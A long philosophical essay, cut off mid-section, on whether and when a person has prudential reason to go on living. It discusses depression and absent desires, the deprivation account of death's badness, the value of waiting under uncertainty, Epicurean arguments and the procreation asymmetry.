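Tully (2017) argues in *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires* that there is more to well-being than getting what one wants. He considers people so severely depressed that they seem to want nothing at all, including prisoners whom Frankl saw lying on their bunks, indifferent even to threats. If what is good for a person is getting what she wants, freedom would not have been good for these prisoners. Tully finds this absurd. He is arguing against a theory of well-being, but his example also counts against inferring that a person who wants nothing has nothing to lose.

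A defender of desire theories might appeal to what the prisoners would want if they were fully informed. Tully replies that information alone does not create desires, so someone who wants nothing might still want nothing if fully informed. The defender could say instead that depression masks desires without destroying them, which would explain why so many desires return when people recover. Tully doubts that satisfying a masked desire is any benefit. He imagines being depressed when a friend cooks his favourite lasagne. He neither wants it nor enjoys it, and intuitively it does him no good.

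He is probably right about that evening. But suppose the friend puts the lasagne in the freezer and he eats it with pleasure after he recovers. The meal is then good for him, although he did not want it when she cooked it. A desire that someone lacks now can matter a great deal if they will have it later.

For Williams, not every future desire counts, because a person's future life must hold out some hope for the desires she has now. This makes it hard to see how someone with no present desires could have any reason to look forward to new ones. Yet people often come to care about things unconnected with their earlier aims. A widower who takes up choral singing at seventy may never have wanted to sing while his wife was alive, but that doesn't make the singing any less good for him.

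Forming new desires isn't automatically a gain, however. Nobody has reason to acquire an itch in order to enjoy scratching it. The widower's new desire is worth having because singing with other people is enjoyable and worth doing, not because satisfying a desire is good in itself.

### What she sees and what is there

Having nothing to live for can mean that a person sees nothing in her future worth living for, or that her future in fact contains nothing worth living for. Cholbi often describes the suicidal person in terms of what she can see, but he requires that her judgement be warranted, and he says that suicide is less rational to the extent that she correctly views her future as worth investing in. He also says that she may misjudge which ends she could come to find worthwhile, whether they would justify the effort or how much time she has, and that depression may distort all of these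 judgements. He is much more confident about what makes such a judgement sound than about anyone's ability to tell when it is.

Parfit (2001) distinguishes what a person has reason to do, which depends on the facts, from the rationality of her choices, which depends on her beliefs. If a woman wrongly believes that her future is empty, her indifference to it may make sense given that belief, but she still has reasons to live.

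Calhoun's theory makes this harder to say, because it ties meaning to the person's own best judgement. Kauppinen objects that people can be deeply mistaken about whether their lives have meaning. In his crisis, Tolstoy knew that he was doing what he thought most worthwhile, such as educating his children and helping the peasants, but he had begun to doubt whether the reasons for doing these things were genuine. A theory on which his own judgement decides whether his life has meaning cannot make sense of that doubt. Kauppinen's objection also implies that people can be wrong in thinking their lives have no meaning.

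Calhoun's discussion of depression includes a less extreme case. Laura Brown, a character in Michael Cunningham's novel *The Hours*, no longer feels moved by the values she has built her life around as a wife and mother. Calhoun thinks these are still her values, but she has become estranged from them. Tiberius is more inclined to say such a person does not fully value those things, though she finds Calhoun's reading a worthy alternative. If Calhoun is right, looking inward and feeling nothing doesn't show that a person has stopped valuing things, let alone that nothing in her future is valuable.

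### Present-based and time-neutral prudence

Suppose a woman knows all the facts, including that in two years she will have friends and work she enjoys, and she is still indifferent. Whether she has a prudential reason to live depends on what prudence is.

*Matters of life and death* distinguishes two conceptions of rationality. On the present-based conception, what it is rational for someone to do depends only on the goals she has now, while on the time-neutral conception her future goals count too. Its example is a smoker who cares neither about lung cancer nor about what he will want later. His present goals give him no reason to stop, yet many people would call him irrational because he will regret smoking.

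The notes apply this to a depressed person who sees no point in living and does not care about his future desires. A defender of present-based prudence can often agree that such a person is making a mistake, because his beliefs about the future are usually false. The same is true of Suzie, another example in the notes, who wants to die with her dying husband although she would soon get over his death. But if someone knew the truth about his future and still did not care, only a defender of the time-neutral view could say that he was overlooking a reason to live.

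Bricker (2014) defends a particularly inclusive form of time-neutrality, in which a prudent person acts to get what he wants, has wanted or will want, and where possible also changes himself so that he wants what he gets. Including past wants is debatable. Parfit once wanted to be a poet but, according to Tully, thought this gave him no reason to write poetry once the desire had gone. Future wants seem different, since a woman of twenty-five who cannot bring herself to care about being seventy still has a reason to save for her old age.

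This reasoning is harder to apply to survival than to pensions. The saver expects to reach seventy and need money then, but the indifferent woman will have her future wants only if she goes on living. If she dies, none of them will go unsatisfied, so if prudence meant only avoiding frustrated wants, they would give her no reason to live. But Bricker's prudent person aims for the best life his circumstances allow, and a life that goes on to include friends and work she enjoys is better than one that ends before them. On this view she has a reason to live now, even if she cannot yet feel motivated by it. Time-neutral prudence also counts future misery in the same way, so what it supports in a particular case depends on what the future contains.

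## The view that the balance of future good and bad decides

If a good future gives even an indifferent woman a reason to live, and a bad one counts the other way, the simplest view is that nothing else affects her prudential reasons. On this view, expected happiness is a reason to go on, expected suffering is an equally strong reason against, and the balance decides. Pointlessness adds nothing once we have counted everything good and bad in a person's future. A man who thinks his work is futile may be miserable because of it, and that misery counts, as does his lack of achievement if achievement is good in itself.

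Philosophers developed this view mainly by asking why death is bad for the person who dies. Their usual answer is the deprivation account.

### From Nagel to Bradley

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, argues that if death is bad, it is bad because of what it takes away, not because being dead is unpleasant. Bach had more of the good of being alive than Schubert because he lived longer, but Shakespeare has not suffered more from death than Proust, although he died earlier. Nagel also argues that people do not value the mere survival of their bodies, since almost everyone would be indifferent to whether they died now or fell into a coma now and died twenty years later without waking.

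Nagel was less clear about how much death takes away. He called death the cancellation of "indefinitely extensive possible goods", since we can imagine anyone's life continuing without end. McMahan, in *Death and the Value of Life*, replies that we can just as easily imagine terrible continuations, and that the same death would be good compared with those. If only the good continuations counted, every death would be an evil, even one that spared a dying patient weeks of agony. McMahan proposes asking what would in fact have happened if the person had not died when she did. Usually she would have lived for a limited time and then died of something else, which explains why it is generally worse to die at thirty than at eighty.

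Ben Bradley turned this comparison into a formula, the difference-making principle, which Timmerman quotes in *Annihilation Isn't Bad For You* (2021). Under this principle, the value of an event for a person is the value for her of the world in which it happens, minus the value for her of the most similar world in which it does not. A "world" is a complete way things could go.

*Value of event E = value of the actual world − value of the nearest world without E*

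Suppose a woman's life up to now has a value of P, and the rest of it would have a value of F. If she dies now, the value of her death is P − (P + F), which is −F, so her death is as bad for her as the rest of her life would have been good.

In Timmerman's example, a woman who dies in a car crash at 30 loses 60 happy years worth 600 units, giving her death a value of −600. A man who dies at 105 loses two happy years worth 20 units, giving his a value of −20. Each lost year was worth 10 units, so her death is worse only because she lost more years.

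On this view, death is good for a person if the future she loses would have been bad overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on death gives the example of Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. In one version, she would have prospered for 25 more years and then suffered for five. If a good year is worth 10 and a bad year −10, she loses a future worth 200, so her death is bad for her. In the other version, she would have had 25 bad years followed by five good ones. That future is worth −200, so her death has a value of +200 for her.

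That verdict depends on the same assumptions as the one about Clara. "Good" is also purely comparative here, since nothing good happens to Hilda after she dies. If she lived through the 25 bad years, she would be in Ruth's position, with a bad past and a future worth having.

Applying the principle to choices raises a further problem, because a death with a positive value may not be the best option. The principle compares a death only with what would have happened without it, whereas someone deciding whether to go on living should compare all the futures open to her. Suppose a man in pain has a future worth −40 without treatment and +60 with it. If he would have gone untreated, the principle gives his death a value of +40, even though treatment would have been much better for him than death.

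Bradley also thinks that a dead person has a well-being level of zero. In a review of Bradley's book *Well-being and Death*, Luper (2009) objects that having no level is different from having a level of zero, just as the number 5 has no temperature rather than a temperature of zero. Either way, the time after a death adds nothing to the total, because it contains nothing good or bad for the person.

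### Why the past drops out

The value of the life already lived drops out of the calculation, and some philosophers think this is a mistake. Bradley, in *How Bad Is Death?*, acknowledges that on the deprivation account, how bad a death is need not depend on how good the life before it was. According to Cholbi (2022), in *Review, F.M. Kamm, Almost Over*, Kamm objects that two deaths can differ in badness even if both people lose equally good futures, because one person had already lived longer or better, or had declined from a good life before dying. Cholbi suspects that deprivationists can accommodate some of this, because they compare whole lives, and the value of a whole life may include more than the sum of its moments.

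Kamm's examples are more persuasive about how much to pity someone who has died than about whether to go on living. A man who dies after eighty splendid years may deserve less pity than one who dies after twenty poor ones, but this does not make another good year less worth having for him.

### Is being alive good in itself?

The formula also doesn't specify what counts toward F. Bradley counts only pleasure and pain, but others could add friendship, knowledge or the satisfaction of desires. Nagel adds what remains when we set aside everything that makes experience better or worse. He thinks this remainder is "emphatically positive", so life can be worth living even when the bad things in it outweigh the good ones.

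Lee, in *The Neutrality of Life*, calls this the positive theory and defends the neutral theory, on which only the goods and bads within a life count. The dispute affects when a life stops being worth continuing. Suppose the goods and bads in someone's next ten years add up to −20. On the neutral theory, those years are worth −20. On the positive theory, if being alive adds 3 units a year, they are worth +10. The life would then stop being worth continuing when the balance of good and bad fell below −3 a year, rather than below zero.

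Lee argues against the positive theory by asking how the value of life itself depends on its length. If it grows in proportion, which is the obvious answer, then an endless life of only neutral experiences of grey, with no pleasure, knowledge or friendship, would have infinite value. That life would be better than any excellent life of finite length, which is very hard to believe.

If every life got the same fixed amount of value, however long it lasted, that amount would have to be large to make a bad life of 73 years worth living. A life of one minute would get the same amount, so it could contain nearly all the net badness of the 73 years and still be worth living. Lee calculates that the suffering in that minute would be about 38 million times as intense as the longer life's average.

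A defender might say instead that the value of life itself rises towards a ceiling. Lee's formula for this is

*value of life itself = c × T / (T + n)*

where T is the length of the life in years, c is the ceiling, and n is the length at which a life earns half of c. With a very large n, the endless grey life again comes out far too well. With a very small n, short and horrible lives do. Lee tests n = 73 as a compromise. A life of 73 years then earns c/2 from life itself, so it can be worth living even if its contents are worth almost −c/2. Now take a good life of the same length whose contents are worth almost +c/2. Its total is just under c, but the endless grey life is worth exactly c and so is slightly better. A one-year life, meanwhile, earns c/74. It can be worth living although it is nearly twice as bad per year as the worst 73-year life that is worth living.

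These comparisons are between whole lives, but for someone already alive, the question is what another year would add. Two of the three versions then do little to support Nagel. If every life receives a fixed amount of value, a living person already has it, and another year adds no more. If the value rises towards a ceiling, each year adds less than the one before. With n at 73, an extra year at age 73 adds only about a quarter as much as the first year did, so an equally bad year could be worth living at twenty but not at seventy. Only the proportional version gives a steady reason to go on, but it also implies that the endless grey life is better than every finite one.

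Lee's argument is strong, but it may matter less in practice than it seems to. Nagel's examples of what is good about simply being alive include perception, desire, activity and thought, and one could count these among the contents of a life. A woman having a hard year may still argue with her sister, follow the news and notice the weather, and a tally of her pleasures and pains may miss the value of this. Lee allows that the lives Nagel's supporters have in mind may not have a negative balance. With a fuller list of goods, the neutral theory could often agree with Nagel that such a life is worth continuing. Someone unsure which of them is right has, if anything, a little more reason to go on, because neither thinks that being alive is bad in itself.

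### Deaths that would have happened anyway

Timmerman uses a case from Parfit to set out a standard objection to the deprivation account. Two assassins, hired independently, shoot Trevor at the same moment. If the first had not fired, the second would have killed him anyway. Trevor's death from the first assassin's shot deprived him of nothing, so by the account's formula it was not bad for him.

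Bergstrom (2014) generalizes the problem. When someone dies, the most similar world in which she does not die at that moment is probably one in which she dies a second earlier or later. The difference in value between the two worlds is negligible, so the formula could make almost any death seem harmless.

McMahan's cases show that intuitions about this vary. A bus kills Joe, aged twenty-nine, and Schmoe, aged thirty. The autopsy reveals that Joe had an undetected disease that would have killed him within two months. It now seems that Schmoe lost more, and that a bystander who could have saved only one of them should have saved Schmoe, as the formula implies. But McMahan also describes a young cavalry officer whom one enemy soldier shoots seconds before another would have killed him. Few people would say that he lost only a few seconds of life. Even in Joe's case, his mother would find little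 comfort in the autopsy, since an early death from the disease would have been a tragedy too.

Timmerman gives three compatible replies on behalf of the deprivation account. One is that we can compare a death with more than one alternative. The death of a patient in agony may be good for her compared with more agony and bad compared with never having fallen ill. Another is that two events can be harmful together even when neither is harmful alone. If neither assassin had fired, Trevor would have had a long life, so the two shots together were very bad for him.

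The last reply is that how much we should regret a death need not match how bad the death is. Betty is about to die of a heart defect. A rich enemy who wants to make her death worse signs a binding agreement to give Betty all her money if she recovers. Betty's death is now worse because it also deprives her of life as a billionaire, but it is no more regrettable than before, since she was never going to recover.

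The replies work reasonably well, though the first two make the theory less tidy because one death then gets several verdicts. The objection matters less to the question of whether to go on living. If Joe had known about his disease, two good months would still have been worth living, and the fact that he would soon die anyway would have given him no reason to discount them. Everyone is in Joe's position, usually with much longer to live, so the fact that we all die, which troubled Tolstoy so much, limits F but does not make it zero.

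### Does a negative balance require anything?

Gorman, in *Living Your Best Life*, discusses a principle called additivism, on which it makes no sense to choose to die unless the bads ahead outweigh the goods. Additivism rules out choosing death when the balance is positive, but it does not imply that someone whose balance is negative ought, for her own sake, not to go on living. That stronger conclusion requires the further premise that people must always do what is best for themselves.

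Kamm's *The Rationality of Suicide* considers several ways to resist adding up future good and bad to decide whether to go on living. One uses parity. Two options are on a par when neither is better and they are not exactly equal, as may be true of careers in music and law. If the careers are on a par, a slightly higher salary in one need not make it the better choice, as it would if they were equally good, and a person can reasonably choose either. If a somewhat bad future can be on a par with no future, a woman who faces such a future and goes on living is making no mistake.

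Kamm also explores categorical reasons, which may bear on the choice separately from the total of goods and bads. Her examples are meaning in life and psychological connectedness, the links of memory, intention and character between a person now and the same person later. A supporter of the symmetrical view would add these to the total. Counting them separately makes no real difference if they make a person's future better for her, but it does if they give her reason to go on even when that reduces her well-being, as with the scientist who suffers to finish her work.

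Kamm's most radical suggestion is that people have a prerogative not to maximise the good in their own lives. Gorman describes the version in Kamm's earlier book, *Almost Over*, where the prerogative has limits. It would not make sense to choose death to avoid a minor operation, or to refuse some suffering now at the cost of greater suffering later. Within these limits, Kamm thinks a person may have sufficient reason both to go on living and not to, even if one choice would give her a better life. Kamm's point is that nobody has to decide by weighing all the goods against all the bads, and Cholbi explains that this does not rest on giving suffering extra weight. The prerogative therefore covers both choices, and it could permit someone to decline a future because it contained something very bad, even if that future was good on balance.

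Gorman rejects the prerogative and prefers to evaluate lives as wholes. In Gorman's example, two 80-year-old women, Amani and Beatriz, each need an operation to survive. Recovery will be excruciating, but ten very good years will follow. Additivism implies the same answer for both women. Gorman thinks the answers could differ, because Amani has met many hardships bravely and would see this as a fitting next challenge, while Beatriz has built her life around the comfort her parents worked to give her. Such a preference might not outweigh ten very good years. But Gorman's main point is that if the operation is best for Amani, considering her life as a whole, it is hard to see what prudential reason she could have to refuse it.

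The comparison with morality does not help Kamm much. Morality permits a man to go cycling instead of volunteering because his own interests compete with other people's. When only Amani's interests are at stake, nobody else's interests compete with what is best for her. Kamm could appeal to the value of autonomy, but Gorman objects that the only person whose control Amani could be free from is herself.

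This objection is good if we know which life would be better. In most real cases the comparison is rough, and then parity can justify either choice without a prerogative to choose the worse one. In either case, the reasons are only prudential, so even on Gorman's view a negative balance would not settle what someone should do, all things considered.

### Uncertainty and the value of waiting

Bradley's formula evaluates a death by what would have happened if the person had not died. Someone looking ahead does not know what will happen, so the usual approach is to calculate the expected value of continuing to live by multiplying the value of each possible future by its probability and adding the results.

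The most likely future can be a poor guide to the expected value. Suppose a man thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the rest of his life will be worth −30 and a 40 per cent chance that it will be worth +80. The expected value is −18 + 32, or +14. On this view, he has reason to go on even though his future will probably be bad. A small chance of something terrible can likewise count against going on.

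A negative expected value does not show that death now is better than waiting. Suppose a woman is ill, and the coming year will be worth −5. She thinks she has a 20 per cent chance of recovering by the end of it and having a future worth +100. Otherwise the rest of her life will be worth −40. The expected value of her whole future is −5 + 20 − 32, or −17.

But living through this year does not commit her to a view about all the years after it. If she recovers, she has a future worth 100. If she doesn't, she can reconsider with better information and perhaps new treatments. The value of waiting therefore includes the 5 units lost during the year itself, but not the predicted −40. A 20 per cent chance of a future worth 100 adds 20, so waiting is worth at least +15, compared with zero for dying now. At these figures, even a 6 per cent chance of recovery would make waiting better.

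This advantage, which economists call option value, exists because death is irreversible. It also applies to other irreversible decisions. A government unsure whether to flood a valley for a reservoir can wait and flood it next year, but it cannot get the old valley back once it has flooded it. Someone who goes on living can correct a mistaken forecast, though she has to live through the time it takes to find out, while someone who dies because of a mistaken forecast loses the whole future she was wrong about.

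Waiting has this value only if time may bring new information or a change for the better, and the wait does not involve too much suffering. There may be little left to learn in the last days of a terminal illness, but there is a great deal to learn in the first months after a bereavement. The argument applies again at the end of the year if there is still a real chance of improvement.

The figures may also be wrong. Brandt, in *The Morality and Rationality of Suicide*, held on utilitarian grounds that a decision to die could be rational, but his warning about depression applies here. If a depressed woman puts her chance of recovery at 2 per cent when it is really 50, her sums will be wrong however carefully she does them. Waiting gives her the chance to estimate it again when she is less depressed.

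## The Epicurean view that death is neither good nor bad for the one who dies

Weighing future good against future bad assumes that death can be better or worse for the person who dies. The Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BCE) denied this. His view is best known as a remedy for the fear of death, but it applies equally to the hope that death will bring relief. In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, he remarks that people sometimes shun death as the greatest of evils and sometimes choose it "as a respite from the evils in life". He contrasts these people with the wise person, who neither objects to life nor fears its end.

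### Two arguments in one letter

Epicurus's main argument concerns experience.

1. Good and bad "imply awareness", so nothing is good or bad for a person unless she experiences it.
2. Death ends all awareness.
3. So death is neither good nor bad for the person who dies.

"Death" here means being dead. Dying can be awful, as Kaufman points out in *Is Death Bad?*, and the dying person is still there to suffer it. The argument also assumes there is no afterlife, and it leaves open how bad a death is for other people.

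Epicurus adds that while we exist our death has not come, and "when death is come, we are not". So a death never coincides with a person for whom it could be good or bad. This second argument does not depend on the claim that only experience matters, so someone who thinks friendship and knowledge are good in themselves could accept it too.

Voorhoeve (2018), in *Epicurus on Pleasure, a Complete Life, and Death*, explains a gap in the first argument. If only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself, then death is not bad in itself, but it could still be bad because of the pleasure it prevents. A woman who sleeps through a concert feels no pain, but she misses music she would have enjoyed.

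In *How to Be Dead and Not Care*, Rosenbaum defends Epicurus with a stronger premise: a state of affairs is bad for a person only if she can experience it at some time. This allows that it may be bad for a man if his friends secretly despise him, since he could find out, but it excludes death, since nobody can find out that she is dead. The premise closes the gap in the argument, but critics who think that missing something good is enough to make death bad will ask why they should accept it.

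### The mirror of the time before birth

In *De Rerum Natura* (translated 1916), the Roman poet Lucretius supports Epicurus by comparing the time after our death to the time before our birth. People not yet born felt nothing when the armies of Carthage shook the world, and Lucretius argues that we will likewise feel nothing once we are dead. He therefore sees nothing terrible in the time after death.

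Mitsis, in *Epicurus on Death and the Duration of Life*, finds two uses of this comparison in the poem. The modest use is to show that being dead isn't painful, which few philosophers dispute. The ambitious use is to challenge the idea that death harms us by cutting life short. If missing the years after our death is a loss, missing the years before our birth should be a loss too, but hardly anyone regrets not having been born earlier.

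The symmetry argument also applies to relief from suffering. A woman born in 1980 missed the toothaches and bereavements she might have had if she had been born in 1950. Few people would say that her later birth benefited her by sparing her those pains. If the time after death is like the time before birth, her death doesn't benefit her by sparing her pain either.

Nagel replied that nonexistence before birth and after death are not alike, because a person could die later than she does, but anyone born much earlier would have been someone else. Kaufman considers an apparent counterexample from McMahan, in which a couple freeze an embryo and implant it fifteen years later. The same human being could apparently have started life fifteen years sooner. Kaufman answers that people care about their own memories, relationships and hopes, and that these could not have begun earlier, since he could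 not, for example, have met his wife before she was born.

Mitsis doubts that identity explains our attitudes. A man might learn that his adoption agency made a mistake and that he is twenty-nine, not thirty. He would have lost a year of his past and still be the same person. Yet he would mind this much less than learning that he will die a year sooner.

Perhaps people care more about the future than about the past. In Parfit's example, a patient wakes in hospital with no memory of the previous day. He either had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today, and he hopes he has already had the ten hours. Parfit thinks this bias is rational. Mitsis replies that it applies only to things we experience. If having a secret admirer is a small good, ten in the past seem better than one in the future, and we never experience death either. But death takes away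 experiences, such as next summer's holidays, and people prefer to have those ahead of them.

The comparison also doesn't settle which attitude we should change. The philosopher Fred Feldman suggested that we might instead try to regret our late births, which Kaufman finds even harder to accept than indifference to death. So Lucretius's argument challenges the deprivation account, but it needs Epicurus's own premises to reach the Epicurean conclusion.

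### Why nobody would be better off dead

Pavelich (2020), in *Is it Possible to be Better Off Dead?*, applies these premises to physician-assisted suicide. Both sides of that debate usually grant that some patients would be better off dead, but disagree about whether this benefit outweighs the dangers of allowing the practice. Pavelich argues that there is no such benefit, because if death cannot harm a person by taking away her pleasures, it cannot help her by taking away her pains, however severe.

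Like Luper, Pavelich distinguishes having no level of well-being from having a level of zero. He thinks that a dead person has no level, so being dead cannot be an improvement even on a very bad life. He does not count existence among the good things a person can lose, because it is what allows things to be good or bad for someone.

Suppose a woman goes blind before she can finish a detective novel. Her blindness thwarts her desire to know who did it. If she instead dies before the last chapter, Pavelich says, her desire is eliminated along with her, rather than thwarted. Similarly, someone who dies with a toothache never gets the relief she wanted, because a person has to be there to feel relief.

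An Epicurean can still explain why people want to avoid a painful future. The pain will be bad for them when it comes, so they have reason to seek treatment, pain relief and company. Pavelich also allows a patient to prefer a shorter life with less pain to a longer one with more, and so to decline chemotherapy or accept palliative care that may shorten her life. The patient is comparing two lives, and she will be alive to benefit from the less painful one. Pavelich thinks this differs from comparing a life with no life at all.

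The hardest case for Pavelich is the mercy killing of animals. Most people think it can be right to kill an animal in hopeless agony for the animal's own sake. Pavelich suggests that the death is good, though not good for the animal, because suffering is bad in itself and the death reduces it. He extends this to people only in the extreme case where agony has left nothing of the person but suffering, and he admits that he may be wrong. He does not address the objection that if less suffering can be good without being good for anyone, less happiness could be bad without being bad for anyone.

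Epicureanism also seems to remove a reason for living. If death cannot be bad for a woman, the happy years she would miss give her no prudential reason to avoid it. Luper complained that Epicureans can have no motivation to live. Even if he is right, the view does not favour dying, since it denies that either option is better for her. Becoming more confident in Epicureanism, as in evaluative nihilism, gives her no new reason to die, and her reasons concerning other people stay the same.

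### Voorhoeve on the complete life

Voorhoeve defends Epicurus while accepting that a death is bad for someone if she would otherwise have had a better life. But he argues that more time would not improve the life of an Epicurean sage, someone who has achieved lasting peace of mind.

Epicurus held that pleasure reaches its limit when a person is free from bodily pain and mental distress. His ancient critics joked that this was the condition of a corpse. Voorhoeve answers that someone without anxiety can become absorbed in a meal, a conversation or a philosophical problem, and can enjoy feeling in control of her life.

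To stay calm, the Epicurean sage must not have strong desires that are likely to go unmet. In the ancient world, these included a strong desire for a long life. Voorhoeve cites estimates that fewer than half of people then reached twenty, and that those who did lived another twenty-eight years on average. So the sage trains herself to want tomorrow's pleasures only on the condition that she is alive to have them. In Williams's terms, she has no categorical desire that her death would frustrate.

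Voorhoeve then adds the premise that missing something is bad for a reasonable, well-informed adult only if it thwarts one of her desires. Death thwarts none of the sage's desires, so her life is complete. She enjoys each further day, but it does not make her life as a whole any better. Epicurus compared the wise to diners who choose the most pleasant food rather than simply the largest portion.

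Scholars disagree about whether Epicurus thought a long happy life could be better than a short one. He said that finite and infinite time contain equal pleasure. A. A. Long and David Sedley take him to mean that pleasure cannot become more intense however long we live, which would allow a long happy life to be better. Mitsis objects that Epicurus would then have no answer to Cicero, who thought that death must be an evil for a hedonist if it ends his pleasures early.

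Voorhoeve's argument applies to very few people. It implies that death is bad for someone who would have become tranquil if she had lived, and he quotes the Epicurean Philodemus, who thought it reasonable to try to live long enough to become tranquil. Voorhoeve also limits his premise about loss so that death can be bad for someone who has no desires about the future because of mental illness but would regain them if cured. He therefore distinguishes a depressed person's indifference to the future from the sage's contentment.

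The conclusion requires sacrifices even from the sage, who must avoid serious commitment to risky projects and cannot have loved ones whose happiness depends much on her being around. The premise about loss is doubtful too. The widower who took up choral singing at seventy had never wanted to sing, but if he had died at sixty-nine he would have missed something good. The comparison with diners works for people who have had enough of life, but most people haven't.

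### Comparing two lives

The main reply to Epicurus is that "better off dead" can be a comparison between two possible lives, one that ends now and one that continues, as it was for Brandt. The person exists in both lives, so the comparison doesn't depend on how she is doing after death.

Frugé, in *Epicureanism and Skepticism about Practical Reason*, separates two conditions on when things can be good or bad for a person. The weaker condition is that things can be good or bad in themselves for her only while she exists. The deprivation account satisfies this condition, because it counts only what happens within each of the lives it compares. The stronger condition adds that something can be good or bad for her indirectly, through what it prevents, only if she exists when it obtains. Epicureans need something like the stronger condition, which is much less obvious than the weaker one.

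Pavelich would answer that one must exist to lose anything. But the claim is only that one of the woman's possible lives contains more good than the other, which does not require her to suffer a loss at any moment after she dies. Pavelich himself lets patients compare a longer life with a shorter one. It is hard to see why that comparison should stop making sense when the shorter life ends today, since that life also has a past that belongs to the woman who lived it. Whether the comparison favours death in a given case still depends on the premises about future good and bad.

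In *Death as a fact of life*, Sušnik (2020) builds on work by Rosenbaum and Shelly Kagan to offer Epicureans a different answer, that an early death can be bad for someone's life without being bad for her. A life consists of facts and events, whereas a person consists of a body and a mind, and Sušnik thinks that only changes to her body or mind can make her better or worse off. For example, a woman might have as much pleasure as anyone could at every moment until she dies in her sleep at thirty. A longer life would have contained more pleasure, but she could never have been doing better than she was.

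This is true of each moment, but the deprivation account is about how much good she gets altogether. Sušnik also accepts that people reasonably care how their lives go, even in ways that never affect them. An architect, for example, may prefer fame after death to fame that ends in disgrace after death. If people can care about the value of their lives in this way, most of the deprivation account's claims about early death can be restated as claims about that value.

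A more radical answer is that merely possible experiences have no value for a person, so she misses nothing of value by not living longer. Frugé thinks Epicureans must accept this, and that if it were true, our practical reasoning would be hopelessly mistaken. When a man decides whether to see a dentist, he compares an unpleasant afternoon with months of toothache, and one of these will never happen. If the one that never happens has no value for him, he cannot weigh it against the other.

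An Epicurean might exclude only what would have happened after the person's actual death. The dentist's patient could then reason normally, but the decision whether to go on living would be a strange exception. If a woman lives on, her later happiness counts, and she can say that an earlier death would have been worse for her, but if she dies, the same years count for nothing. This standard cannot help her decide, because what it counts depends on what she chooses. Comparing lives seems a better guide than any of these alternatives, though it does not address Epicurus's claim that there is nothing bad about being dead.

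### Death as relief but never as loss

Some people accept half of the Epicurean view, saying that the dead miss nothing but that at least their pain is over. This combination is ancient. Pavelich notes that Cicero's Epicurean spokesman compared leaving an unpleasant life to leaving a theatre, and Lucretius has Nature ask a man who no longer enjoys life why he wants more of it. Nature's reason is that everything always stays the same, which is plainly false of most people's lives.

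The view that death can be a relief but not a loss is inconsistent without a further premise. The dead do not miss pleasure, but they do not enjoy being free from pain either. Death can be neither a relief nor a loss if a benefit or harm requires somebody to experience it, but it can be either if comparing possible lives is enough. The further premise would have to be that preventing a person's suffering is good for her even if she no longer exists, while preventing her happiness is bad for her only if she is there to miss it.

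Ebert (2013), in *Good to Die*, comes close to this position. He imagines Claudio, who starts talking to Rebeca in a bar and spends a happy life with her, though he would have been slightly happier with her friend Joana. The deprivation account implies that talking to Rebeca was bad for him. Ebert finds this absurd and says that talking to her was merely less good than the alternative. He concludes that death is almost always good for the one who dies, but often less good than not dying.

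Only the second half of that conclusion matters to a choice. Being given £10 is good, but that is no reason to take it instead of £100. If living on would be better for someone, calling her death "good" gives her no reason to prefer it. Ebert's view may be consistent, but it still implies that she would lose out by dying, and only describes that loss in milder terms.

Voorhoeve's sage suggests another way to keep half the view, that death is not bad for the one who dies. Epicureans allowed her to prefer death to severe, prolonged pain, and death cannot frustrate that desire. If satisfying it were good for her, and she had no desires that death would frustrate, her death could be good for her and not bad. But this gives up Epicurus's first premise, since she would never experience the benefit. It also applies only to someone who really has no unconditional desires and whose indifference does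 not come from illness or a mistake about her future.

The remaining option is to say that happiness and suffering differ in value, for instance because happiness is only conditionally good while suffering is unconditionally bad. That claim would need its own defence, because Epicurus treated pleasure as good and pain as bad, and his argument about death applies equally to both.

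## The view that happiness counts for keeping a life going but not for starting one

One defence of treating happiness and suffering differently starts from a common attitude to having children. Most people think a couple have a strong reason not to have a child if any child of theirs would live in constant agony. But if the child would be happy, few people think its happiness gives the couple a reason to have it, or that they do anything wrong by staying childless. Together, these judgements are called the procreation asymmetry.

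The asymmetry applies only to starting lives, so its defenders can still count happiness as a reason to continue one. But they need to explain why happiness should count in one case and not the other.

### Narveson's argument and McMahan's name for it

The modern debate began with Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*. Critics had objected that utilitarianism would oblige people to have as many happy children as possible. Narveson replied that the classical utilitarians wanted everyone to be as happy as possible, which means that anyone who exists should be as happy as possible, not that there should be more people.

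Narveson illustrates the mistake with a country called Fervia. Its king announces that the Fervians' happiness is about to rise sharply, because a city of very happy Martians will soon join the country. The average will go up, but no Fervian will be happier. He thinks that having a happy child raises the general happiness only in this sense. Nobody is happier than before, including the child, who was not in a less happy state before it was born.

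Misery counts against starting a life, even though happiness doesn't count for starting one, because of what it takes to break a duty. Suppose we have a duty to relieve suffering. We comply with it if nobody is suffering, or if we relieve the suffering of those who are. We break it only if somebody suffers when we could have prevented it. Parents who knowingly have a child with an incurable, agonising disease break this duty. But a couple who decide against having a happy child break no duty to make people happy, because there is no child they have failed to make happy. Narveson compares this to promising. We ought to keep the promises we make, but we have no duty to make more promises so that we can keep them.

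He later put the view in a slogan: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Carlsmith (2021) quotes the slogan in *Making happy people is good. Just ask the golden rule* in order to reject it.

McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, named the view "the Asymmetry" and found a gap in Narveson's defence of it. Narveson holds that being conceived neither benefits nor harms anyone. This explains why a possible child's happiness does not count, but it seems to imply that the child's misery does not count either. McMahan suspected that Narveson was instead relying on the idea that an act is wrong only if it is worse for some actual person, who would then have a complaint. This idea would explain both halves of the asymmetry, because a miserable child would have a complaint and a happy child who never exists would not. But to use it, Narveson would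 have to give up his claim that being conceived cannot harm anyone.

In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer imagines a button that would create Eve, who would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering, without making anyone else worse off. If nobody presses it, Eve never exists and so cannot object, and Pummer says there can be no "ghostly" complaints.

A living woman is in a different position from Eve. If she dies, an actual person will have had a shorter life, with less happiness, than she might have had. She can't complain after her death, but "complaint" here means that an outcome is worse for someone who exists at some time, and she did exist. Narveson was in favour of making people happy, and that includes her. McMahan (2013), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, quotes Ronald Dworkin expressing the same attitude. Dworkin thought it unimportant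 that there be more people, but very important that a human life, once begun, should "flourish and not be wasted".

Anyone who holds this combination of views must reject Epicureanism, because it requires that death can be worse for the person who dies.

### Satisfied, frustrated or cancelled

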